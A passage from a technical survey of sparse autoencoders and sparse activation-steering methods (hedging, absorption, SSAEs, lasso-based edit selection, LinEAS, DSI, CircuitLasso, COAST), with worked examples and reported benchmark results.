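The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty. If the directions d_j were fixed, finding the best feature values for one token would be a lasso problem, with the directions as the variables and the feature values as the coefficients. An SAE only approximates the solution, because its encoder has to estimate all the values in one step and they cannot be negative. SAE training can also change the directions if that lowers the loss, so its errors are not limited to selecting the wrong variables from a fixed set, as the lasso's are.

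Newer versions drop the L1 penalty. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest feature values on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, so the number of features kept can vary between tokens. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. In all of them, whoever trains the SAE has to decide roughly how many features should fire on an average token. This number is the SAE's L0, which is different from the L0 of an edit.

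Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so most evidence about these errors comes from artificial activations. The researcher chooses a set of concepts, assigns each one a direction, and creates each activation by adding the directions of the concepts present.

### Hedging: one feature for two concepts

The simplest case has a parent concept, a child concept that never appears without it, and an SAE with only one feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) works through an example where the parent appears alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on another 10%. Ideally, the SAE's feature would match the parent's direction alone.

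Let the two directions have length 1 and be at right angles, and let θ be the angle by which the feature leans from the parent towards the child. Leaving out b and the penalty, the expected error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error on tokens with the parent alone, and the second is the error on tokens with both. At θ = 0 the total error is 0.10. Increasing θ slightly from 0 lowers the second term in proportion to θ but raises the first only in proportion to θ², so a small lean always reduces the total error. The minimum is at about 17 degrees, where the error is 0.07 and the feature contains 0.3 units of the child for each unit of the parent.

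Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They also trained a one-feature SAE on data where the parent feature was present on 25% of tokens and the child on a fifth of those. The SAE's feature contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation predicts.

A higher L1 penalty did not fix this. The child never appears without the parent, so including part of the child in the parent's feature does not make the feature fire on more tokens. When the two concepts were positively correlated but not parent and child, only a strong penalty prevented hedging. When they tended to avoid each other, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, regardless of the penalty. Independent concepts did not mix, because the constant b absorbed the second concept's average contribution.

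Hedging happens when there are more concepts than features, which is almost certainly true of SAEs for language models. To measure it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to SAEs they had already trained and then continued training. If the SAEs were hedging, the old features should lose whatever they contained of the concepts that now have their own features; otherwise, they should not change. The old features shifted more along the new features' directions than along random ones. The shift was much smaller in wide SAEs but persisted even at 65,536 features, the widest they tested.

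In one case, a single added feature came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component along the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Before the addition, steering with the "rel" feature would also have pushed the model slightly towards style sheets.

### Absorption: gaps in a general feature

With a second feature, the SAE can represent both parent and child, but the sparsity penalty causes a different error. When both concepts are present, the SAE can represent them with two features of value 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If it instead learns one feature whose direction combines the two, that feature needs a value of √2, so the penalty drops to 1.41 and the reconstruction is still perfect. The parent feature then stays at zero whenever the child is present. Combining directions lowers the penalty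 here, just as selecting the proxy did in the three-variable example.

This is called feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that seems to stand for American cities but does not fire on New York or Detroit, where more specific features fire instead. These specific features contain both the general concept and their own.

Both parts of the error affect editing. Suppose a developer ablates a flattery feature, but a feature for praising poems has absorbed part of the concept. On prompts about poems, the flattery feature is already zero, so ablating it leaves the praise unchanged. Steering with the poem feature would make the model more flattering in general.

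Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring, for example, the first 128 features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on. This forces general concepts into the early features, and any gaps in those features increase the reconstruction error. But each inner group acts as a narrow SAE, so it hedges.

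Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent feature's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by changing the weight of the inner groups in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. Neither error disappeared, and Chanin and colleagues do not expect a single weight to suit every feature.

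### Too few features per token

An SAE can learn the wrong features even when it has exactly as many features as there are concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 50 randomly correlated concepts, with an average of 11 present on each token, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the concepts correctly. At 18, some features were mixtures of concepts, but many were still right. At 5, every feature was a mixture of correlated concepts, and the features for the most common concepts were the worst.

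At this L0, the wrong features give a lower training loss than the correct ones, so poor optimisation does not explain why the SAE learned them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE with the correct features and let only five of them fire per token. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE.

A case with two concepts shows why. Suppose that only one feature can fire on each token, and that concept A appears alone on 40% of tokens and together with concept B on another 40%. A feature that represents only A misses B whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. A feature that combines A and B in a 0.6 to 0.4 ratio is worse when A is alone but much better when both are present, and its average error is about 0.15. Hedging involves the same trade-off, but here B may have a good feature that the one-feature limit prevents from firing.

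The general proof starts from the correct features and tilts feature i slightly towards concept j. For a small tilt ε, the expected error changes by about

−2ε × P × M

where P is the probability that feature i fires while concept j is present but its feature is left out, and M is the average product of the two concepts' strengths on those tokens. All the other effects are proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the error. This applies to every pair of concepts for which P is above zero. If 11 concepts are present and only five features may fire, that will be nearly every pair, which is why the damage reaches every feature.

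The proof assumes an SAE with no constant b and requires only that concepts sometimes appear together. In the trained SAEs, which did have a constant, features mixed in positively correlated concepts with a positive sign and negatively correlated ones with a negative sign, but did not mix in uncorrelated ones. Negative correlations are very common in language because most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. Steering with it would push the model away from Harry Potter, and the reverse of the Harry Potter direction may not correspond to any concept.

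This is a problem for anyone who wants small edits, because a very sparse SAE seems like the natural place to find them. Researchers also tend to compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and at a low L0, mixtures would score better than the correct features.

For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a suitable L0 of around 200 in the layers they examined. Below that, the features' directions overlap more, which is a sign of mixing, and small sets of features classify text less accurately. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Measuring the overlap is more useful for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding the best one, and there may not be a single best value. In one layer of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others.

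If the right L0 is uncertain, a value that is too high is safer than one that is too low. In the toy model, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

### How well SAEs recover known concepts

*SynthSAEBench* tests several types of SAE under more realistic conditions. Its standard version plants 16,384 concepts in 768-dimensional activations, with about 34 present at a time. Most concepts belong to hierarchies, and their directions overlap slightly. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, so at least three quarters of the concepts cannot have their own feature. This limit is deliberate, because SAEs for real models are also too narrow.

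The benchmark scores each feature as a detector of the concept it matches best, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the concept's appearances on which the feature fires. A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these concepts more accurately than the SAEs do, although the labels give the probes a large advantage.

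Reconstruction quality was again a poor predictor of feature quality. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their features one after another for each token, had the best reconstruction but detected concepts poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best features. Stronger correlation between concepts improved reconstruction for most SAEs and lowered their F1 scores only slightly, probably because hierarchy and overlapping directions were already causing most of the errors.

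These figures may be optimistic for real models. Every planted concept is a fixed direction, the case SAEs are designed for, but some concepts in language models may not be. The average also covers only concepts that are the best match for some feature, and leaves out the thousands that have no feature.

### Learning from differences between inputs

In the lasso example, adding data in which the proxy varied independently could repair the selection. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to learning the features themselves. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is trained on the difference between the activations of two texts, so whatever the texts have in common cancels out. The paper's example pairs a pretty pink round matte frame with an ugly grey round metallic one. Each description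 involves five concepts, but only three change.

The SSAE must rebuild these differences from as few changes as possible. To see how this discourages mixing, take two concepts A and B, and compare the correct directions with a dictionary that contains A and the mixture A + B:

| What changes between the texts | Features needed with A and B | Features needed with A and A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 1 |
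| Only B | 1 | 2 |
| Both, by unrelated amounts | 2 | 2 |

The mixture never reduces the number of features needed, and it requires an extra one whenever B changes alone. If A and B are strongly correlated, such pairs will be rare, so the correct directions have a smaller advantage, but they still need fewer features on average. Hierarchies also become easier, because the difference between a sentence about a poodle and one about a golden retriever contains the breed but not the concept "dog".

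Joshi and colleagues prove that the SSAE recovers the directions of the changing concepts, up to order and scale, under four main assumptions. Activations must be linear in the concepts. The directions of the changing concepts must be linearly independent, so their number can't exceed the activation's dimension. The changes must be varied enough to cover all those directions. For any two concepts, some pairs of texts must differ in one but not the other, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. If A and B always changed by equal amounts, one feature for their mixture could represent a change that requires two features with the correct directions, and something like absorption would return.

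Ordinary text may not meet these conditions. Random pairs of sentences from a large corpus differ in many ways, so the changing concepts could easily outnumber the entries of the activation. Concepts that are either present or absent may not vary continuously. The theorem also assumes that the limit on the number of changes equals the true average, which nobody knows for real text, so choosing an SSAE's sparsity is still a problem, as it is for ordinary SAEs.

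In a test with two correlated concepts, the correlation between each concept and its best feature averaged 0.90 for the SSAE, 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a probe. However, the texts in each pair differed in at most one concept, so the data had already separated the two. The SSAE's advantage over ordinary SAEs was much smaller on a refusal dataset, where it scored 0.62, ordinary SAEs 0.57 to 0.61 and the probe 0.90. On sycophancy, the SSAE scored 0.71, ordinary SAEs 0.52 to 0.63 and the probe 1.00. Someone who already has labelled examples of refusal would do better to train a probe on them.

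### Four labelled concepts in real models

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how much correlation these methods can withstand in real language models. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They could set the correlation between the science and positive labels anywhere from 0 to 1 by changing how often science sentences were positive.

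They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained probes and SAEs on the activations. The SAEs were of four types: ReLU (the standard type with an L1 penalty), top-k, SSAE and SpADE, which can represent concepts with more irregular shapes. They also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text. For each concept value, they picked the feature that correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on test sentences in which the four concepts were independent. A feature that mixed science with positive sentiment would have a lower correlation on those sentences.

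Probes and SpADE held steady until the training correlation reached 0.5 and then got worse, though probes remained the best method up to 0.9. SSAEs held steady even at a correlation of 1. That setting may be less extreme than it sounds, because sentiment seems to have varied freely outside the science domain, which would leave some pairs of sentences that differed in only one of the two values. Among the SAEs trained on the generated sentences, SSAEs and top-k did best overall. The public SAEs were about as good, and on Gemma SSAEs did not beat them. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, and probes got sharply worse at 0.9.

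The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the SSAEs used each model's last layer and the other SAEs used a middle layer. In pilot runs, the other SAEs tended to do worse on the last layer. The sentences are also much simpler than ordinary text, so these thresholds may not apply to other concepts.

Correlations of 0.5 or more between unrelated concepts are probably uncommon in a large and varied corpus. They are much more likely in a small set of prompts collected to study one behaviour, such as harmful requests that are mostly about chemistry. An SAE trained on broad text and then applied to those prompts may therefore have better features than one trained on the prompts alone.

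Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues measured how many by training probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most SAEs, accuracy levelled off at around ten features, though ReLU SAEs were still improving somewhere between 10 and 50. Even simple properties such as tense and sentiment did not fit well into a single feature.

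### Clean features with messy effects

Mueller and colleagues tested whether editing a feature changes only the concept it tracks. They clamped the best feature for each concept value at five times its highest value in the training data, then used probes on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The log-odds of the target value almost always rose as intended, but those of many unrelated values also changed, even though most features tracked a single concept.

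They define a feature's selectivity as the change in its target divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts, ignoring signs. These are the averages for three types of SAE, by model and by the correlation in the SAE's training data:

| SAE type | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
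| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so a score of 0.3 means each moved, on average, about 40% as much as the target. The most selective single feature scored 1.29.

Selectivity did not consistently fall as the training correlation rose. SSAEs, which correlation had affected least, were no more selective than top-k SAEs. So correlation in the training data cannot be the main cause of these side effects. A feature may track one concept in the input and still affect several later computations. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output made steering stronger but slightly less selective.

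One sample suggests that correlation can add to the problem. With a science feature switched on, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl born with a heart condition. When the feature came from an SAE trained on data in which science and positive sentiment were fully correlated, Gemma also called the girl "brave".

Clamping at five times the maximum is a strong intervention, and a gentler edit might have had fewer side effects. But the side effects were predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the change in the target was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering with each separately, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. A developer could measure the side effects of each candidate alone and add the results to get a good estimate for a pair, though nobody has shown that this works for edits to many features.

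### What a sparse choice among these features can achieve

When candidate features mix concepts, the smallest edit may not be the one that changes only the intended concept. Take the hedged feature from the parent-and-child example, made up of 0.96 units of the parent and 0.29 of the child, and suppose the SAE also has an accurate feature for the child. Changing only the parent requires adding the first feature and subtracting 0.29 of the second, an edit with an L0 of 2. Using the first feature alone gives an L0 of 1 but changes both concepts. A search for the smallest edit will return the single feature unless it also penalises changes to the child. If many concepts are mixed together, changing just one could require many features.

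Splitting has a similar effect. If a concept is spread over ten features, an edit to only one or two may work on the prompts used to choose it but fail on prompts where the other features represent the concept. For a concept such as sentiment, an edit with an L0 of about ten might match the model's representation better than one with an L0 of 1.

Mixing also makes the selection step harder. If two otherwise unrelated features each contain 0.3 units of the same concept, their directions overlap by 0.09, and both values rise when that concept is present. The overlap is small, but many small correlations can together violate the irrepresentable condition.

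If the mechanism depends on a concept that the SAE has no feature for, no selection method can find that mechanism. The search will return the closest available features instead, and editing them may still change the behaviour. Training another SAE could also produce a different set of features, so a claim about which features matter applies only to the SAE they came from.

It would therefore be unwise to treat a sparse selection from an SAE as a list of the model's own variables. The selection can still give a developer a short list of directions to investigate, and sometimes an edit that works well on the prompts tested. It is most useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts are involved. If the developer already suspects a concept and can label examples of it, a probe will usually find it more accurately.

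## Choosing the smallest edit: the optimisation problem and the methods in use

A developer with a list of candidate features still has to decide which ones to change and by how much. If the output responds roughly linearly to small edits, finding the edit with the smallest L1 size is a lasso problem, and the irrepresentable condition applies. However, the variables in this lasso are not the feature values described by a table of correlations.

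### The edit as a lasso

Suppose a developer wants to lower some score of the model's output, such as the log-odds that it tells a user a wrong answer is right. The sensitivity g_ij is the rate at which this score changes on prompt i as feature j increases. One backward pass through the model gives the sensitivities of all the features on one prompt. If a steering edit adds δ_j to each feature j, the score on prompt i changes by about

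g_i·δ = g_i1 δ_1 + g_i2 δ_2 + … + g_im δ_m

Let t_i be the change the developer wants on prompt i. To find a small edit that comes close to all the targets, we can minimise

½ Σ_i (t_i − g_i·δ)² + λ(|δ_1| + … + |δ_m|)

This optimisation problem is the lasso, with each prompt as an observation, the target changes as the outcome, and the edit δ as the list of coefficients. The data column for feature j holds its sensitivities on all the prompts. This is a first-order argument, not an established theorem about language models, so it is only as good as the linear approximation, which can easily become inaccurate for large edits.

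For steering, it matters whether features have similar effects, but not directly whether they fire together. Two features can have nearly identical columns without ever firing on the same prompt, if both feed the same later step, and features that always fire together can have very different columns.

Correlated firing matters again when the edit is an ablation. Removing a fraction a_j of feature j changes the score by about −a_j z_ij g_ij, where z_ij is the feature's value on prompt i, so each entry in the column is now activation times sensitivity. If the sensitivities are about the same on every prompt, the columns are roughly proportional to the features' values, and a chemistry feature that fires whenever the harmful-intent feature does will be hard to tell apart from it. Clamping at c gives entries of (c − z_ij)g_ij, so similarity in both the features' values and their sensitivities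 matters.

The number of prompts also limits how many features such an edit needs. A lasso problem always has a solution with no more nonzero coefficients than observations. So if a behaviour depends on 300 features and the developer uses 50 prompts, there is an optimal edit that changes at most 50 features. That limit would come from the number of prompts, so the edit's size would not be evidence of the mechanism's size.

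### What the irrepresentable condition requires

Suppose some edit to the mechanism's features alone would hit every target, and let s be the list of signs of its changes. For any other feature j, regress its column of sensitivities on the mechanism's columns, without an intercept, and call the coefficients c_j. The lasso can leave feature j out only if

|c_j·s| ≤ 1

The coefficients c_j describe the changes to the mechanism that best approximate the effect of one unit of feature j. If one unit of feature j can replace more than one unit of the edit, using it reduces the L1 size, so the lasso includes it. The lasso therefore includes a feature outside the mechanism if that feature has a similar pattern of effects across the prompts and a stronger effect per unit.

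In the regression examples, every variable had a variance of 1, so the penalty did not favour any variable merely because of its units. But sensitivities have no common scale. The errors here also come mostly from the model's nonlinearity, not from random noise as in those examples, so more prompts of the same kind will not average them away.

### One mechanism feature and one readout feature

Take a single prompt on which the developer wants the score to fall by 2. One feature belongs to the mechanism that makes the model defer to the user, and its sensitivity is 0.8. A later readout feature, which prepares the words "You're right", has a sensitivity of 1.0. Many edits would hit the target exactly, including these three:

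| Edit | Change to mechanism | Change to readout | L1 size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanism only | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | −0.98 | −1.22 | 2.20 | 1.56 |

Minimising the L1 size selects the edit to the readout alone, because the readout moves the score furthest per unit of change. Minimising the L2 size, the square root of the sum of squared changes, selects the third edit, which spreads the change over both features. The first two edits tie under L0. Allowing some error does not help find the mechanism either, because the lasso edits only the readout for every λ below 2. The condition's value is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25, which is above the limit.

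The readout may well be a real step in producing the flattering reply on this prompt. But editing it leaves the model's deference in place, and the model could express that deference in other words.

The feature L1 selects also depends on the units. Suppose we rescale the autoencoder so that the readout's values are twice as large and its direction is half as long. The model and the autoencoder's reconstructions are unchanged, but the readout's sensitivity is now 0.5. Hitting the target with the readout now takes a change of −4, so L1 selects the mechanism, whose edit has an L1 norm of 2.5. Most SAEs prevent this particular rescaling by giving every direction the same length. Even then, equal changes may not be comparable across features, since a change of 2 may be trivial for a feature that ranges up to 50 and enormous for one that stays below 1.

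A second prompt can settle the choice without any decision about units. Suppose it asks the model to mark answers with a tick or a cross, so the words "You're right" never appear. The mechanism still has a sensitivity of 0.8, the readout has none, and the target is again −2. Only one edit now meets both targets, a change of −2.5 to the mechanism and nothing to the readout, so minimising L0, L1 or L2 gives the same result. The condition's value falls to 0.625, so the lasso also selects the mechanism alone, for any λ small enough to give a nonzero edit.

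With many prompts, let f be the fraction that resemble the second one. The condition's value is

1.25(1 − f)

so the lasso leaves out the readout once f is above one fifth. As with the chemistry questions in the regression case, a handful of such prompts in a large set would not be enough for the lasso. They would still reveal the problem to someone who insisted on hitting every target.

Prompts on which the output should stay the same can enter the problem with a target of 0, but they help in a different way. If the second prompt is replaced with one where the readout has a sensitivity of 1, the mechanism has none, and the developer wants no change, the only exact edit is again −2.5 to the mechanism. The condition's value is still 1.25, because this prompt gives no new information about how well the mechanism can imitate the readout. For small λ, the lasso changes the mechanism by about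 −2.5 and the readout by −0.25λ. That is much better than editing the readout alone, but the readout is still among the selected features.

### Matching the activations of better text

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a whole block's activation mixes helpful, irrelevant and harmful features, so steering all of it is needlessly intrusive. Several methods therefore edit only selected individual entries of the activation. They differ from the lasso above mainly in what the edit is meant to match.

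Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, use two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones. Their method, LinEAS, replaces each neuron's value z with ωz + b, where ω = 1 and b = 0 leave the neuron alone. It fits these numbers for all the chosen layers together, in four steps:

1. Run the non-toxic sentences through the original model and record every neuron's values.
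2. Run the toxic sentences through the edited model. For each neuron, sort both sets of values and add up the squared differences between them.
3. Adjust all the ω and b to reduce the total over neurons and layers.
4. Move each ω towards 1 and each b towards 0 by a fixed amount, setting any that are already close to exactly 1 or 0. Then shrink each layer's edits as a group, which can remove whole layers.

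The fourth step applies a sparse group lasso penalty, which combines an L1 penalty on each neuron with a penalty on each layer. A single number, γ, sets the strength of both.

The loss does not measure toxicity in the output. It falls as the edit removes any difference in activations between the two sets of sentences, whatever the cause. If the 32 toxic sentences were also shorter or more often about politics, LinEAS would be trained to remove those differences too. The penalty favours small edits that remove a lot of the difference, but it does not separate toxicity from anything that goes along with it in the samples.

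The main toxicity results used γ = 0, so they are evidence about joint training across layers but not about sparsity. Toxic completions on one benchmark fell from 4.0% to 0.7% for Gemma-2-2B and from 3.9% to 1.9% for Qwen-7B. As Rodríguez and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 0.1 on Qwen-7B, the share of activations that the edit changed fell from about 100% to about 1% before the reduction in toxicity began to weaken. So about 99% of the original edit was unnecessary, at least on these benchmarks. The remaining 1% may not be where the model represents toxicity, because a different 1% might have worked too.

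In other tests with the penalty, they trained edits that made Gemma-2-2B write about day, night, elephants, football or fishing. With strong penalties, the edits tended to fall in the same layers for all five concepts. But edits that were sparse within layers concentrated at positions 14 to 16, while edits that changed many neurons in a few layers concentrated at positions 5, 8 and 9. If the penalty alone can move the edit to different layers, we should not treat the edited layers as the location of the concept.

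The LinEAS paper also tests two of these edits at once and reports how often both concepts appear in the same sentence. The rate was 1.3% with an earlier method that fits each layer separately, 16% with LinEAS without the penalty, and 19% with the penalty. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the layers together.

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, go further and interpret the entries kept by a sparse selection as causal mediators. Their method learns a steering vector together with a mask that switches its entries on or off, and puts an L1 penalty on the mask. In tests on three behaviours, including power-seeking, masks that kept 10–30% of the entries retained 97–100% of the full vector's effect. However, their guarantee assumes that the mask has recovered the true mediators, so it does not establish that the mask has done so.

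It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes to the sparsity. The published objective adds the penalty when the method trains for the target behaviour and subtracts it when the method trains for the opposite. The method samples both cases equally often, so for any given mask the penalty cancels out on average. Much of the sparsity may come from the final step, which sets small mask entries to zero.

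### A fixed budget of neurons

Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), the method of Ernst and colleagues, limits the number of neurons directly, so it uses L0 instead of L1. Its goal is to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. The developer chooses a budget n, and the method then proceeds as follows:

1. Record each neuron's average value on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. The difference between the two is the neuron's proposed change.
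2. Multiply that change by the neuron's sensitivity on the prompts without examples. This gives its attribution, the first-order estimate of its effect on the correct answer.
3. Start with the n neurons that have the largest attributions.
4. Repeatedly adjust the strength of each change to make the correct answer more likely, recomputing the gradients and allowing other neurons to replace those in the set, but never keeping more than n.

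The fourth step is necessary because the effects of edits do not always add up. Ernst and colleagues give an example in which a value x feeds two branches and the output is their product, x². At x = 1, one edit adds 1 to the input and another adds 1 to one of the branches. The first-order estimate of their total effect is 3, but the output rises by 5. If we make the branch edit first and then recompute the gradient for the input edit, the estimate improves to 4.

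Real models have the same problem. On an English-to-French task in Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 neurons with the highest attributions made the correct answer less likely. With pairs of neurons from different layers, the best result required a different strength for each.

Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks. In six of them the answer was absent from the prompt (abstractive), as when naming a country's capital, and in six it was present (extractive), as when picking the fruit out of three words. These are the average accuracies with 64 neurons. "Ranked" means the starting set from step 3 with one common strength, and "refined" means the result of step 4:

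| Model | Abstractive, ranked | Abstractive, refined | Extractive, ranked | Extractive, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Without any edit, the averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.28. Step 2 uses a modified gradient meant to be less erratic. At 64 neurons, this modification alone improved accuracy in three of the six settings, while refinement improved it in all six. Refinement changes both the choice of neurons and their individual strengths, so the accuracies do not show how much of the improvement came from choosing better neurons. But a substantial share of the final neurons were not in the starting set, so a researcher who ranked neurons by attribution would report different locations for the same task than one who optimised the edit.

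One way to handle the problem of units is to measure each change in multiples of the neuron's usual difference. L0 does not depend on units, but the proposed changes still determine the starting set and guide the search.

Two further results make it harder to treat the selected neurons as the mechanism. When only a small number of neurons could be edited, edits spread across layers clearly outperformed edits confined to one layer a third of the way through the model. With 64 neurons or more, editing a single layer was effective. So neurons in quite different places can have the same effect, as Wang and Veitch found with attention heads.

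The other result comes from steering Gemma-2-9B to include given concepts in its writing. Ernst and colleagues looked at 150 concepts for which an edit to 256 neurons worked well. They found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of these edits, though the concepts ranged from grammar to subject matter. They suggest that these neurons support processes shared by many concepts. If so, the neurons may work like the readout in the example, as convenient places to influence the output whatever the concept. Nearly all the neurons were in the last two thirds of the model, which fits this explanation. However, concepts with more neurons in common also tended to have related meanings, so the rest of each selection seems to depend on the concept.

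### Regressing on activations

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply the lasso much more literally. Their method, CircuitLasso, makes no edits while it searches and computes no gradients through the model. It looks for the connections in a circuit by predicting later components from earlier ones:

1. Run a set of prompts through the model and average each component's activation over the tokens of each prompt.
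2. Scale every predictor to the same length.
3. For each component, run a lasso on the components that come before it.
4. Treat each nonzero coefficient as a connection.

The columns here hold activations, so the irrepresentable condition applies in its original form, and features that fire together can easily replace one another. Averaging over tokens makes this worse because two features that fire on different words of the same sentence become correlated.

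Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 artificial circuits from InterpBench, whose true connections are known, and on one circuit from a real task. They counted missing and extra connections as errors. CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors per circuit on average and took 16 seconds. The best gradient-based method they compared it with, EAP-ig, made 2.98 and took 49 seconds. A nonlinear version made 2.84 errors but was 3.7 times slower than the linear one.

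This result is less impressive than it looks for a method that never intervenes, because the artificial circuits have only 3.3 connections on average. A method can make few errors in total and still miss more than half of such a circuit. CircuitLasso missed 1.9 connections per circuit and EAP-ig missed 1.65. CircuitLasso added only 0.44 false connections per circuit, slightly fewer than EAP-ig. We would expect a strong penalty to leave out connections.

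When Yin and colleagues ran the method on SAE features from GPT-2 small, it produced the kind of error that the theory predicts. They used 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features per layer. Some of the connections made sense, such as a chain of features for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. But the method also linked the last feature in this chain to a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst. They consider this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

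They also used the lasso to correct a biased classifier that had learned to predict professions from biographies in which gender correlated with profession. The lasso selected the features that best predicted profession, and the researchers then read them and set those related to gender to zero. With Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on balanced data rose from 69.6% to 77.5%. In the group with the worst results, it rose from 4.1% to 50.5%, and to 92.9% after they retrained the classifier.

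The lasso selected the gender features because they were useful predictors in the biased data. The researchers could remove them because they already knew that gender was the proxy and could recognise it in the features. For a developer, the most practical use of such a method may be to produce a short list of features that probably includes some proxies and then check it by hand, though this would not help with a proxy that nobody recognises.

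### Does L1 reduce side effects?

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compared L1 and L2 directly. They worked with queries, the vectors an attention head uses to decide which earlier tokens to draw on. The models had to write out a path through a small grid, and steering was meant to make the path short, safe or long. For each kind of path, the researchers averaged the feature values over examples to get a prototype. They then steered by moving the current feature values step by step towards the target prototype and away from the other two.

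The comparison was between an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty and an otherwise identical one trained with an L2 penalty. Side drift was the change in distance to the non-target prototypes. In all three models, both versions approached the target about equally well, but the L2 version had more side drift, by a factor of up to 4.9 at the stronger of two penalties.

In this test, the penalty applied only to training the features, and the edit could change any number of them. So the result supports steering with sparse features, but it doesn't show whether a sparse edit has fewer side effects than a dense one. The measure is also internal to each autoencoder, so moving less relative to the other two prototypes does not guarantee that the text changes less in other respects.

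Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas did test a penalty on the size of the edit, though it was L2. They steered a model's feedback on programming exercises towards six levels of thinking, from "remember" to "create". Without steering, the model strongly favoured "evaluate". With the penalty, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the outputs meant to be "evaluate" were on target, against 2% of those meant to be "remember". The average over all six levels was 18% with the penalty and 25% without it. The penalty had mostly kept the model at its default, which is shrinkage again, so the "evaluate" results alone would have made the small edits look very effective.

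### Making some changes more expensive

L1 and L2 charge the same for a unit of change in any feature. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, make the price depend on how the model uses its activation space. Let Δ be the change an edit makes to the activation. They measure its cost by

Δᵀ Σ Δ

where Σ is the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over activations h from a reference text. This cost equals the average of (h·Δ)², so it is high if the edit moves along directions in which activations are usually large. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely the edited activation must align with the steering direction, keeps its length constant, and finds the cheapest edit that meets both requirements.

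To see how the weighting can change the choice, return to the mechanism and the readout, with sensitivities of 0.8 and 1.0 and a target of −2. For simplicity, leave out the requirement about length and let the two features' directions have length 1 and be at right angles. These are the cheapest exact edits for three kinds of reference text:

| On the reference text | Change to mechanism | Change to readout |
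|---|---|---|
| Both have a mean square of 1 and do not fire together | −0.98 | −1.22 |
| As above, but the readout has a mean square of 4 | −1.80 | −0.56 |
| Both have a mean square of 1 and a mean product of 0.8 | 0 | −2 |

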